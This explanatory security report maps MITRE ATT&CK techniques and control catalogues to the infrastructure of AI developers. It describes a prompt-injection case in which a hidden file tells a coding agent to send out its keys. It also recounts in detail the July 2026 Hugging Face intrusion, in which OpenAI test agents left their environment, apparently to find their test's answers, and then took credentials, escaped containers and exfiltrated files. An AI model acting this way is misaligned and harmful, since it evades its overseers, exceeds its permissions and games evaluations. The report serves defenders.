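A notebook can also let an attacker in without anyone opening a file. Marimo, an open-source notebook, runs as a small web server. In May 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported an intrusion that began at a Marimo notebook exposed to the internet and reached cloud credentials and a database. ATT&CK classifies this kind of entry as Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) if the attacker used a software flaw, or External Remote Services (T1133) if they could connect without exploiting one. A safe file format would not prevent either, but keeping notebooks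 on a private network blocks both routes, and storing no cloud keys on the notebook machine leaves an intruder much less to take. Defenders can watch for outside connections to notebook servers and for use of a notebook's credentials elsewhere.

### Sessions and keys

The LiteLLM malware and the Marimo intrusion both exposed credentials, which are often worth more to an attacker than a researcher's laptop. Their value depends on whether they work on other systems and for how long.

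Device-bound sessions, a form of the token binding that MITRE recommends, limit an attacker's ability to use a stolen session on another computer. The laptop keeps a secret key in a protected chip, and the website regularly checks that the laptop still has it. An attacker can still use the session from the researcher's own laptop while the malware remains there, so the developer has to watch for odd behaviour on that laptop as well as logins from other devices.

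Short-lived credentials deal with the second. A key stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Automated malware can do a lot in 30 minutes, and it can collect the next token if it is still running. But someone who buys a stolen batch, or an attacker sorting through thousands of victims, will find that most of the one-hour tokens have expired. PyPI already lets software projects publish with tokens that expire within minutes. LiteLLM's account of its compromise suggests that stolen credentials gave the attacker access to its publishing system five days after the poisoned Trivy release. A token that expired within minutes would have been much less useful to the thief.

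What an intruder can do with such credentials inside the cluster is a matter for the cluster's own controls.

### When a coding agent follows a poisoned instruction

A researcher might ask a coding agent to tidy up a project in which one file contains hidden instructions to send the agent's access keys to an outside address. If the agent follows them, the attacker gets the keys without exploiting a software flaw or getting the researcher to open anything suspicious.

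Until recently, ATT&CK had no good place for this attack. MITRE defines the Execution tactic as running code that the attacker controls, and its August 2026 list of Execution techniques had no entry for prompt injection, which is planting instructions for a model to follow. Version 20 added two entries, which Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists as Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699). The hidden text fits the first because it reaches the agent through material the agent reads.

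MITRE's entry on compromised dependencies (T1195.001), as edited in November 2026, also covers the instruction files and "skills" that people download for coding agents. If the poisoned text came in one of those, this entry applies as well. If the agent then runs a shell command, Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) applies too. MITRE ATLAS also has a label, *Triggered* (AML.T0051.002), for injections set off by a user's action or an event, often against agents.

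So the event fits existing techniques, and a team should record more than one because they call for different controls. T1195.001 calls for vetting the files. This is harder than vetting software because, MITRE warns, plain-language instructions may pass scanners built to find malicious code. MITRE also warns that attackers may change a skill after it has gained users or hide the instructions in a second document, so a reviewer has to check later versions and linked files too. T1698 calls for limiting what the agent may do after reading untrusted text, for example by requiring approval before it contacts a new address. T1059 calls for running the agent in a container, under its own account, with few rights.

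I would prioritize the last of these controls because it works even if the agent is fooled. Requiring approval is less effective than it looks, because a researcher who gets a hundred requests a day will soon stop reading them.

An agent that deletes a dataset because it misunderstood its instructions fits none of these entries, since there is no attacker. The container and the separate account would limit that damage too.

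### Whether "supply chain compromise" is too broad

MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), the parent entry T1195, covers attacks ranging from altered source code to intercepted shipments, and lists six mitigations. One of them, Boot Integrity, checks that a machine starts with genuine system software. This matters for a server that someone tampered with on its way to the data centre, but it would not have helped against the LiteLLM compromise. A security team that lists only "supply chain compromise" as a risk therefore can't yet tell which controls to buy.

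T1195.001 is specific enough to suggest two controls, pinned versions and an internal package store, both directly relevant to the LiteLLM case. However, it overlaps with T1195.002, which covers tampering with an application's source, updates or finished releases. LiteLLM's maintainers might reasonably say that T1195.002 describes what happened to them, but for a company that installed LiteLLM as one component among hundreds, it was a compromised dependency. MITRE lists TeamPCP's attacks under T1195.001.

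Using a narrower label can also leave out a useful mitigation. In MITRE's August 2026 copy, the parent entry recommended running software with the lowest privileges it needs. The November version of T1195.001 doesn't list that mitigation, though it is the one that limits the harm after a bad package gets through. Both entries list Vulnerability Scanning, and attackers apparently got into LiteLLM through the scanner. Scanning is still worth doing, but the scanner shouldn't have access to the credentials used to publish releases.

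A more useful entry in an AI developer's risk list would name what arrives, which machine receives it and which credentials are accessible from that machine, for example "a new Python package on a laptop with cluster access".

### What the controls cost researchers

| Control | Cost to the researcher | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware login keys | A few seconds per login, and trouble if a key goes missing | Issue two keys |
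| Device-bound sessions | Almost none where browser and service support them | Start with the cluster's login page |
| Short-lived credentials | A long training run fails if its token expires | Renew tokens automatically |
| Pinned versions | Regular maintenance | Update in batches, with tests |
| Package mirror with a delay | A wait for new releases | A fast lane for urgent requests |
| Safe weight formats | Converting old files | Convert once, on an isolated machine |
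| Isolated development machines | Slower set-up and blocked downloads | Provide ready-made environments |

Pinning also makes experiments easier to repeat, because their software doesn't change, and researchers may care about this more than security. They are more likely to complain about the mirror and the isolated machines. Delaying a nightly build by a week defeats its purpose. If the controls take 15 minutes a day from each of 200 researchers, the total is 50 hours a day, about what six people work. Researchers can fairly object that they would lose this time every day to prevent something that may never happen.

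Researchers can also bypass the controls. Someone who can't install a package at work may try it on a personal laptop, with a personal account and a copy of the company's code, where the security team sees none of it. I think this is the best objection to strict rules, and it applies most to rules without exceptions.

But the incidents themselves also disrupt work. After the LiteLLM compromise, an affected company had to find every machine that had installed the package and replace every secret on it, and research that depended on those secrets had to wait. TeamPCP later breached GitHub through a poisoned code editor extension and took about 4,000 internal repositories, according to a May 2026 report that MITRE cites.

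A reasonable compromise is to give researchers two environments. In the first, they can install anything, but it holds no company credentials and cannot reach the cluster or the checkpoint store. The second has cluster access and accepts only pinned packages from the mirror. Most early experiments with a new tool need only the first. This arrangement slows researchers mainly when they move work from the first to the second. At that point, the developer can check new dependencies and convert model files before they reach the systems that hold the weights.

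## Cloud, identity and container techniques in training clusters

If an attacker has a researcher's session on the training cluster, how far they can get depends largely on the identities that the cluster's own programs use, because those identities can often read data that no single researcher can.

### How the parts fit together

A node is one machine in the cluster, often with eight GPUs. A scheduler decides which nodes run which job. AI developers commonly use the schedulers Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which comes from running web services.

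Jobs usually run in containers, which Kubernetes groups into pods. Containers on the same node share its operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than separate machines are. A control plane starts and stops the pods and stores the passwords and keys they need. The nodes also share storage, because every machine in a training run needs the same data and checkpoints.

A training job may restart when nobody is there to log in with a hardware key, so programs need identities of their own. In Kubernetes, a pod acts under a service account and carries a token to prove it. In the cloud provider's systems, permissions belong to a role, such as one that can read a particular storage area. Each rented machine has access to a metadata service, an internal address where programs can fetch temporary credentials for the machine's role. A container on that machine can often fetch them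 too, unless somebody blocks its access.

Suppose the invented developer runs 40 jobs on 500 nodes, and every node has the same role, which can read the whole checkpoint store. This is convenient because any job can run on any node. But a flaw in any one job, even an intern's data-cleaning script, exposes the checkpoints of all 40.

Giving each service account its own cloud role would limit the exposure to one job's checkpoints. *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* (dylanmtaylor.pages.dev, 2025) recommends this for production clusters, although the author's own cluster is a basic type that doesn't support it. The flagship training job would still have access to the flagship model's weights, but an attacker would have to compromise that job to get them, rather than whichever job is least secure.

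### The main techniques and the traces they leave

An intruder on the cluster is likely to use some or all of these techniques, roughly in this order:

| Technique | Purpose | Trace | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) | Act as a real user or program | A familiar identity used from an unfamiliar place | Short-lived credentials and one role per job |
| Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Collect passwords, keys and tokens within reach | A container fetching its node's credentials, or a burst of reads of stored secrets | No metadata access from containers |
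| Container and Resource Discovery (T1613) | Learn what is running | A job listing other teams' pods | Service accounts that can list only their own pods |
| Escape to Host (T1611) | Get from a container to its node | A new container with access to the node's files | Admission control, meaning rules that refuse unsafe pods before they start |
| Application Access Token (T1550.001) | Reach other systems with a token | A token in use somewhere its owner isn't running | Tokens that work for one service, and separate credentials for each cluster |
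| Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | Read the checkpoints | A read by a job with no reason to make it | Storage permissions for each job |
| Transfer Data to Cloud Account (T1537) | Copy data to the attacker's own account with the same provider | A copy to, or sharing with, an unknown account | A rule that allows only the company's accounts |

Many of these traces are hard to spot because the attacker's requests succeed normally. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) gives the example of a program querying the control plane for its own permissions, which may be an intruder looking around, but management tools make the same query. The article suggests recording normal use for a couple of weeks, excluding programs that have good reason to make the query, and focusing on cases where a request for tokens or secrets follows.

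Pods renew their service account tokens often, so a few hundred pods produce a constant stream of requests, and an alert on each one would be useless within a day. A better rule alerts when a node requests a token for a service account that no pod on that node uses. The rule needs an up-to-date list of which pods run where, and that list can stop updating without anyone noticing.

The developer also has to keep the right logs. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service leaves its control-plane logs off by default and charges for storing them. A team that leaves the audit log off to save money loses its record of token requests, secret reads and new privileged pods.

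Admission control rejects a pod that requests too much access to its node, but it doesn't stop an attacker who breaks out through a flaw in the operating system. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that such flaws make containers a poor security boundary. Untrusted code is safer in a separate virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes an AI-driven attack in May 2026 in which the intruder used a connection to the container engine to escape a notebook's container, then reached Kubernetes credentials. This kind of escape is easier to prevent because an ordinary notebook rarely needs that connection.

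The last technique in the table can bypass the outbound cap of 1 MB/s discussed earlier. If the storage service copies a checkpoint directly to another customer's account, the data may never cross the network on which the developer enforces the cap. The developer therefore has to enforce the rule about permitted accounts in the cloud provider's permission system.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

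Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that anyone can upload. Programs called workers run in its production cluster and process the datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. In July 2026, intruders used these workers to get into several of the company's internal clusters.

The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI models. They had left the environment where OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July, after the two companies had found the same stolen credentials.

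Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the main account from the defender's side. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Investigators recovered these largely from logs on an outside machine that the agents used as a base. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, fell on Saturday 11 July. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems.

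The agents began with a malicious dataset that caused a worker to return files from its own machine before they had run any code on it. These files included the worker's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which contained passwords and tokens. Hugging Face's filter had rejected an earlier attempt to reach the metadata service. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* explains that the filter checked only remote addresses, so it did not check the request for a local file. A second flaw in the dataset loader then let the agents run code on the worker. OpenAI counts 41 workers on which they eventually ran code.

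According to trackr.live, nearly every later step used a credential that the cluster accepted or a permission that somebody had already granted, rather than another software flaw. The agents took a node's credentials from the metadata service and used them to request tokens for a storage driver, the component that attaches disks to pods. The control plane issued tokens valid for 24 hours. The driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission rule blocked pods with full access to their node. The agents created one, took control of its node and spread to eleven nodes using pods that came back after deletion.

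The agents also read the cluster's stored secrets. One object held 136 keys, including one for Hugging Face's private network and another for a connector that several clusters shared. The company had mistakenly given the connector full administrator rights, and the agents used its credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

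The agents also stole a key for signing identity tokens. A stolen token expires, but someone with the signing key can make new ones that the issuing system has no record of. The agents used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file connected with their test.

Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently containing the test's challenges and solutions. It found no tampering with public models, datasets or published software. The company lost more of its own material, which OpenAI lists as four private code repositories and credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging system. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation, found that the agents had searched the company's Slack for information about their test.

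Several controls worked. The agents proposed a change to private code to reach the build system, but a policy on what the build system may run kept malicious edits out of its scripts. The cloud provider's permission checks refused the real changes the agents attempted. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out. An attacker who wanted to cause damage would not have limited these requests to dry runs.

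Hugging Face's security tools also connected the warning signs but rated the resulting alert too low to page the on-call team, and the agents remained active for most of a weekend before anyone cut them off.

The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first used to analyse the logs during its investigation refused much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. The analysis mattered because the agents had encrypted much of what they took. A plain text search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding them. Replacing only the credentials found by that search would have left most of the stolen ones in use.

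### Which repair answers which technique

Hugging Face published its first list of repairs in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). noze also lists a block on metadata access, and trackr.live lists the replacement of the signing key.

| What the agents did | ATT&CK technique | Reported repair |
|---|---|---|
| Used a dataset to read files and run code on a worker | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), then Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Closed the flaws in the dataset loader |
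| Took a node's credentials | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) | Blocked metadata access from pods across the cluster |
| Created a pod that gave them control of its node | Deploy Container (T1610), Escape to Host (T1611) | Introduced stricter admission controls |
| Kept returning after the deletion of their pods | No clean match | Rebuilt the compromised nodes |
| Read stored secrets and became administrators elsewhere | Unsecured Credentials (T1552), Valid Accounts (T1078) | Replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others |
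| Forged identity tokens | Forge Web Credentials (T1606) | Replaced the signing key |
| Worked through the weekend after the tools had noticed them | None | Set serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day |

ATT&CK has entries for most of the steps. Hugging Face thought a capable human could have found the same weaknesses, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques "mundane". The speed and number of attempts were new, which is a separate problem for any catalogue of past methods.

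It is less clear which repair would have been enough on its own. OpenAI reports that one agent with only a node's credentials could see little beyond that node, and the control plane refused its requests for secrets. But OpenAI also reports that another agent used a worker's own service-account token to read the shared connector's credential. If an ordinary worker's token was enough for that, the agents could have reached other clusters even if the developer had blocked metadata access and refused unsafe pods. The developer would also have needed to stop workers from reading such secrets and, as Hatagale recommends, give each cluster a separate credential with fewer rights.

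Replacing a stolen credential doesn't correct the permissions that made it valuable, and it may not end the thief's access immediately. After a company replaces a signing key, some services may keep accepting the old one until they refresh their list of valid keys, which can take hours. trackr.live recommends keeping the key in a system that can sign with it but never release it. A separate program should check each signing request, since an intruder could otherwise get forged tokens signed without stealing the key.

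Wiz had already shown the danger of metadata access. Its researchers uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, ran code on the service that runs models for users, and retrieved credentials from the metadata service. The 2026 agents came in through a different service, and a fix for one service doesn't necessarily cover another. Hugging Face afterwards had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*.

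### Where two mappings disagree

Elastic and Hatagale, who wrote for the penetration-testing company SecureLayer7, both mapped the intrusion to ATT&CK from public accounts. Elastic lists eight techniques and sub-techniques, while Hatagale lists twenty, some of them for steps the agents took before they reached Hugging Face. The lists share only three identical entries: Exploit Public-Facing Application, Unix Shell and Valid Accounts.

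Much of the difference is in the level of detail. Elastic lists Unsecured Credentials as a single entry, while Hatagale divides it into files, cloud metadata and private keys. But Elastic leaves out Escape to Host, even though it describes how the agents took over a node and recommends detection rules for privileged pods. A team that copied only Elastic's technique list could miss the need for admission control. Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage, and its article is partly a guide to the detection rules in its own products.

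The malicious dataset is harder to label. Elastic puts it under both Exploit Public-Facing Application in ATT&CK and AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) in ATLAS, specifically the Data sub-technique. The ATT&CK label fits because the attacker sent input to a public service and exploited flaws in how it handled that input. The workers weren't directly exposed to the internet, but they processed datasets uploaded by the public.

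The ATLAS label fits less well. A supply chain attack normally reaches a victim through something the victim has chosen to use, such as a training dataset, but nobody at Hugging Face chose to use this dataset. Accepting strangers' files is the company's business, so checking where the dataset came from would have helped little. The repairs that mattered were fixing the loader and isolating the workers.

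If a researcher at an AI developer downloads a poisoned dataset from Hugging Face, the supply chain label would fit better, and checking the source would be worthwhile. If the file also exploits a flaw in the developer's own loader, the team still needs to isolate the machine that opens it. The same file can therefore need different labels at two companies.

Hatagale also found no ATT&CK technique that fit well with how the agents kept their access. ATT&CK's persistence techniques mostly involve leaving something on a machine, such as a scheduled task. These agents used nodes they controlled to fetch a program again and reinfect each new temporary environment, so a search for leftover files on any one machine could have found nothing.

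### What the catalogue describes poorly in GPU clusters

The techniques used against Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers would work in most large Kubernetes installations. Training clusters have some further weaknesses that ATT&CK covers only in general terms.

A training cluster's scheduler runs other people's code on many machines, so a malicious job looks much like a legitimate one. ATT&CK's Container Orchestration Job (T1053.007) comes close to describing this, but it covers scheduled containers in systems such as Kubernetes. In many Slurm installations, every node holds the same secret key for confirming who submitted a job, so an intruder who controls one node may be able to pose as any user. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping untrusted work on a separate cluster. For jobs that can read the most valuable weights, it can also require reviewed code and record exactly which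 version ran.

Ray is open-source software for spreading AI work across many machines. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent about seven months breaking into Ray clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. The attackers used the clusters' computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and could also access passwords, cloud credentials and AI models.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the missing login check was a flaw. It had designed Ray to run code for anyone who could connect, on the assumption that owners would keep it on a trusted network. Because of the dispute, some vulnerability scanners did not flag the problem, so a team that relied on its scanner might have left Ray exposed. The ATT&CK label depends on who is right, as with the exposed Marimo notebook, but in either case the owner should put Ray on a private network and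 require a login.

High-speed interconnects such as InfiniBand let one node read and write another node's memory without involving the second node's operating system. This makes training faster, but ordinary security software on the nodes can't see the traffic. An intruder could use such a connection to gather pieces of a model's weights from many machines onto one. The developer can divide the interconnect so that jobs cannot reach each other's nodes. It can also give the interconnect no route out of the cluster, so that the intruder has to move the weights out over a network the developer monitors.

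Routine traffic can also hide a theft. The 1 TB model in the earlier example has 500 billion weights. A checkpoint used to resume training must also store the optimiser's working numbers, which can bring the total to about 14 bytes per weight, or 7 TB. Saving one every hour means writing 168 TB a day. A thief who copies the 1 TB of finished weights to another machine in the cluster adds about 0.6% to that, too little to trigger any sensible volume alarm.

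The files taken from Hugging Face were smaller still. Besides the 731 MB download, the agents took a private 16 MB archive, which they encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded to a public Hugging Face dataset. At 1 MB per second, the archive would take 16 seconds to transfer and the 731 MB file about 12 minutes. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that moved data out, about 0.3% of the total.

Inside the cluster, an alert should depend on who or what is reading a checkpoint and where the copy goes. It is normal for a training job to read its own checkpoint after a crash, even at several terabytes, but a data-processing job that reads 20 GB of the same checkpoint should trigger a call to whoever is on duty.

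## From an attack technique to a security control

An intruder who controls a training job can read its checkpoints using the job's own permissions. ATT&CK lists this technique as Data from Cloud Storage (T1530), but a developer can't work out what to build from that label alone. Published mappings list candidate controls for each technique, though a link between a technique and a control guarantees less than most readers assume.

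### What "mitigates" means

A control *c* mitigates a technique *t* if it prevents or hinders at least one procedure in P(*t*), the set of all procedures for carrying out *t*. The control may have no effect on the other procedures.

Three procedures for T1530 show how much this matters. A stranger could find that someone has left the checkpoint store open to the public. A thief could use a stolen key from a computer elsewhere. Or, as in the standard example, an intruder could take over a training job and use its permissions. MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage* (2019) lists six mitigations, which would work roughly as follows:

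| Mitigation | Store open to the public | Stolen key used from outside | Training job's own permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Finds the open setting | Little effect | Finds permissions the job doesn't need |
| Encrypt Sensitive Information | Depends on who can use the decryption key | Little effect if the stolen key allows decryption | None, because the store decrypts files for the job |
| Filter Network Traffic | Blocks unknown addresses | Blocks unknown addresses | None, because the request comes from an expected address |
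| Multi-factor Authentication | Works if the store then demands a login | Works if the store demands a second factor | None, because no person is logging in |
| Restrict File and Directory Permissions | Closes the store | Limits what the key can read | Limits the job to its own files |
| User Account Management | Closes the store | Makes keys expire sooner | Gives the job a narrower role |

All six links are correct, but three of the mitigations do nothing about the standard example. The other three limit the damage but can't prevent it, since a training job has to read its own checkpoints. In its advice on cloud data, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, lists only the last two mitigations in the table for T1530. Its advice gives only slightly less protection against this route, though comparing the number of mitigations alone would make it look much weaker.

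One control can mitigate dozens of techniques, and one technique can have dozens of controls. Several of those controls may block the same procedure and leave another open, so counting the links between controls and techniques is a poor way to measure protection.

People also use "control" to mean an ATT&CK mitigation, a catalogue control or an implemented safeguard. User Account Management is an ATT&CK mitigation. AC-6, Least Privilege, is a control in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue written to suit any organisation. Many of its controls have blanks to fill in. AC-3(2), for instance, requires two people to approve certain actions, but each organisation specifies which ones. One example of an implemented safeguard is a storage rule that lets the flagship model's training job read that model's checkpoints and no others.

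An attacker encounters only the safeguards a company has actually implemented. A company can adopt least privilege as a policy and still give a shared connector full administrator rights by mistake, as Hugging Face did.

### How MITRE's research centre maps the NIST catalogue

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* project has published more than 6,300 links between the NIST controls and ATT&CK. Its analysts decide which controls are in scope, compare them with ATT&CK's mitigations and then with individual techniques, and record a link wherever a control helps against a technique. Anyone can look up the results on the Mappings Explorer website.

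The scope rules matter a good deal to an AI developer. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 MAPPING SCOPE* includes 11 of the catalogue's 20 control families. It leaves out physical protection, personnel security, audit, incident response, training and four others, mostly because these are procedural or detect attacks without preventing them. It also leaves out techniques attackers use before getting in, such as reconnaissance.

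The mapping also leaves out control enhancements, which are numbered additions that make a control stricter or more specific. A developer can therefore use the mapping to find AC-3, Access Enforcement, but not its enhancement AC-3(2), the two-person rule.

Because of these exclusions, a missing link may mean that the control doesn't help, or that it helps but belongs to a family nobody examined. The analysts also haven't always followed their own rules. They give IR-5, Incident Monitoring, as an example of an out-of-scope control, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Incident Response Capability Group* shows that an older version of the mapping linked it to a technique for hiding emails.

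### The Cloud Controls Matrix

A developer that rents its cluster may find a newer mapping more convenient. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) describes how the Center linked ATT&CK to the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The mapping covers more than 200 controls in 17 areas and has over 900 links. The Matrix addresses both cloud providers and their customers, so it helps a developer work out which safeguards to demand from its provider. The Center also gives a reason for each link, which it doesn't do in its list of NIST controls for T1530.

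A control linked to a technique may still give little protection against some attacks that use it. In Bergeron and Bah's example, the control AIS-05, automated application security testing, can mitigate up to 20 techniques and sub-techniques. One is the compromise of software dependencies (T1195.001), because the guidance for AIS-05 includes scanning third-party libraries for vulnerabilities. This scanning helps against some compromised dependencies, but a scanner that looks for known flaws would probably have missed the malicious LiteLLM releases, which were on PyPI for only 40 minutes.

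### Mappings that are several versions old

MITRE releases a new major version of ATT&CK twice a year, and mappings take a long time to catch up.

| Mapping | ATT&CK version | Major versions behind v20 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest NIST SP 800-53 mapping on Mappings Explorer | 16.1 | Four |
| Cloud Controls Matrix, January 2026 | 17.1 | Three |
| The Center's target for its mappings in 2026 | 18 | Two |

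The Cloud Controls Matrix mapping was a version behind when it came out. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) announced the version 18 target in February and a plan to use AI for the updates.

The lag matters more for some techniques than for others. Data from Cloud Storage has been in ATT&CK since 2019, and the controls for it change slowly. Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) was added in version 20, so none of these mappings includes controls for it. A developer that chose controls only from the mappings would leave out its coding agents.

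A developer can do some of the updating itself. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes a free editor that marks every link whose technique has changed between two versions of ATT&CK, including changes to its name, description or mitigations. New techniques have no existing links to mark, so somebody also has to read the list of additions.

### The checkpoint store, worked through

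The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1530 Data from Cloud Storage* lists 32 NIST controls, one of them twice. Eleven concern access control and six concern identification. Some are clearly relevant to a checkpoint store, such as Least Privilege and Boundary Protection. Others have little obvious relevance, such as Wireless Access, Access Control for Mobile Devices, and Authentication Feedback, which covers hiding a password as someone types it. The list has no strength scores, so all 32 look equally important.

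The Center does score some cloud companies' own products, but a score for a whole technique can be wrong for the attack route a developer cares about most. For example, the Center rates Google's default encryption of stored data as "significant" protection against T1530, though that encryption wouldn't hinder a training job with permission to read the files.

The less obvious entries, such as System Component Inventory (CM-8) and Information Management and Retention (SI-12), can be useful because they might prompt a team to look for old copies of the weights in forgotten folders. That search would probably help more than another login rule.

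The invented developer could reduce the list to four controls and add three that the scope rules exclude. It then has to fill in the blanks and write each requirement so that a test can fail it:

| NIST control | Requirement | Test | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | A training job can read only its own run's checkpoints | A test job requests a dummy checkpoint from another run, and the store refuses | An intruder who controls the right job |
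| CM-5, Access Restrictions for Change | No one person can change the store's access rules | An administrator tries to open a test store to an outside account, and nothing changes until a colleague approves | The cloud provider's own administrators |
| IA-5, Authenticator Management | Credentials for the store expire within an hour | A tester reuses a job's token after 61 minutes and fails | Malware that collects each new token |
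| AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | Checkpoints can go only to the cluster, the inference service and one named backup | A tester tries several other destinations, including another account with the same provider, and every copy fails | Theft from a permitted destination |
| AC-3(2), Dual Authorization | Two people must approve any export of weights, any new permission to read them and any change to code that runs with that permission | A tester with one stolen test session attempts all three and fails | Two people who collude, or a malicious package that both approve |
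| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | All machines together send out at most 1 MB per second | A hundred machines send dummy data for an hour, and no more than 3.6 GB arrives outside | Code, keys and small models |
| AU-2 and AU-6, event logging and review | The store logs every read, and a read by an unlisted job pages someone within 15 minutes | A tester makes such a read on a Saturday night | An intruder who uses a listed job |

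The Center's list contains the first four controls. It also contains AC-3 and SC-7, but not their enhancements for two-person approval and exfiltration. Both logging controls belong to a family that the Center excludes.

One of the past cases MITRE lists supports the rule on changes to access. The group Storm-0501 changed the settings of its victims' storage accounts so that it could reach them from outside. A developer that restricted who could read its files, but not who could change the access settings, would be open to the same approach.

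MITRE's suggested detection may not be enough for the logging requirement. *Multi-Platform Cloud Storage Exfiltration Behavior Chain* (MITRE, 2025) looks for a burst of reads by a new user or role, followed by a transfer to an outside address within a short period, such as ten minutes. The standard example doesn't fit this pattern, because the role is old and the cap on outbound data stretches the transfer over days. Checking reads against a list of which jobs may read which files doesn't depend on the thief using a new role or moving the data quickly, though the list takes more time to maintain.

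None of the controls in the table protect weights in GPU memory, because T1530 covers only data in storage. The inference service also has its own copy of the weights, which needs a separate table.

### The SL5 Standard

A developer can also start by deciding how strong an attacker it must withstand, then work out what that would take. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) does this for the most capable attackers. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, means security that could plausibly stop a government's top-priority operation. The standard compares such an operation to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

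The draft (version 0.1, March 2026) is an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning a selection of its controls adapted to one kind of system. It focuses on measures that take years to arrange, so that AI developers could reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would be in one building. Only tested and signed code could run there, and researchers couldn't use notebooks or other interactive coding tools inside. An attacker couldn't use a stolen browser session from the internet, so the attack in the standard example would fail early.

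Much of the draft concerns matters that the Center's mapping excludes:

- Facilities: the rooms would have no windows, and their walls would block radio signals that might reveal what the computers are doing. People would enter through double doors that let in one person at a time.
- Hardware: AI chips would keep their memory closed to the computers that host them, encrypt the data they exchange and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements, and a chip company needs to know about them before it finishes a design.
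- Personnel: the company would place every job in one of five sensitivity levels and rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months. Only people at the top level could enter the most protected areas unescorted, and always in pairs.

The draft also shows how much a control's meaning depends on how its blanks are filled in. Thiergart and colleagues fill in AC-4 with a rule that holds *incoming* data in a separate area until it passes screening for poisoned training examples and similar attacks. The checkpoint-store table uses the same control for *outgoing* files. Two companies could therefore both report that they have implemented AC-4 when their rules cover entirely different data flows.

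For exfiltration, the draft requires hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave an enclave, but gives no figure. For the theft of a 1 TB model to take a year, the limit would have to be about 32 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is about 8,000 tokens per second, enough for 160 AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second. A company planning to automate its research would want far more agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the models' reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results. If nine tenths of the text is reasoning, the same limit would be enough for 1,600 agents.

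These controls have major drawbacks. Developers would have to carry any data over the transfer limit between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. They name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI in the acknowledgements, but state that this doesn't imply endorsement. The draft has no measures specific to a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out, though many of the same barriers would apply.

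Few developers need all of this today, but a company that intends to reach this level in 2029 has to choose its buildings and talk to chip suppliers well before then. Lists of attack techniques don't include these lead times.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is writing its own overlays for a much wider audience. It called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* attributes the new name to a 29 September executive order that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's subject hasn't changed, and one planned overlay still covers predictive systems such as those that sort job applications.

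The overlay most relevant here, on security controls for AI developers, doesn't exist yet. In January, NIST (2026) planned five volumes of voluntary overlays, with the developers' volume fourth. It hoped to publish drafts of the first two by mid-year and finish the series in 2027. In October, the project page still had only the January outline, which covers predictive AI.

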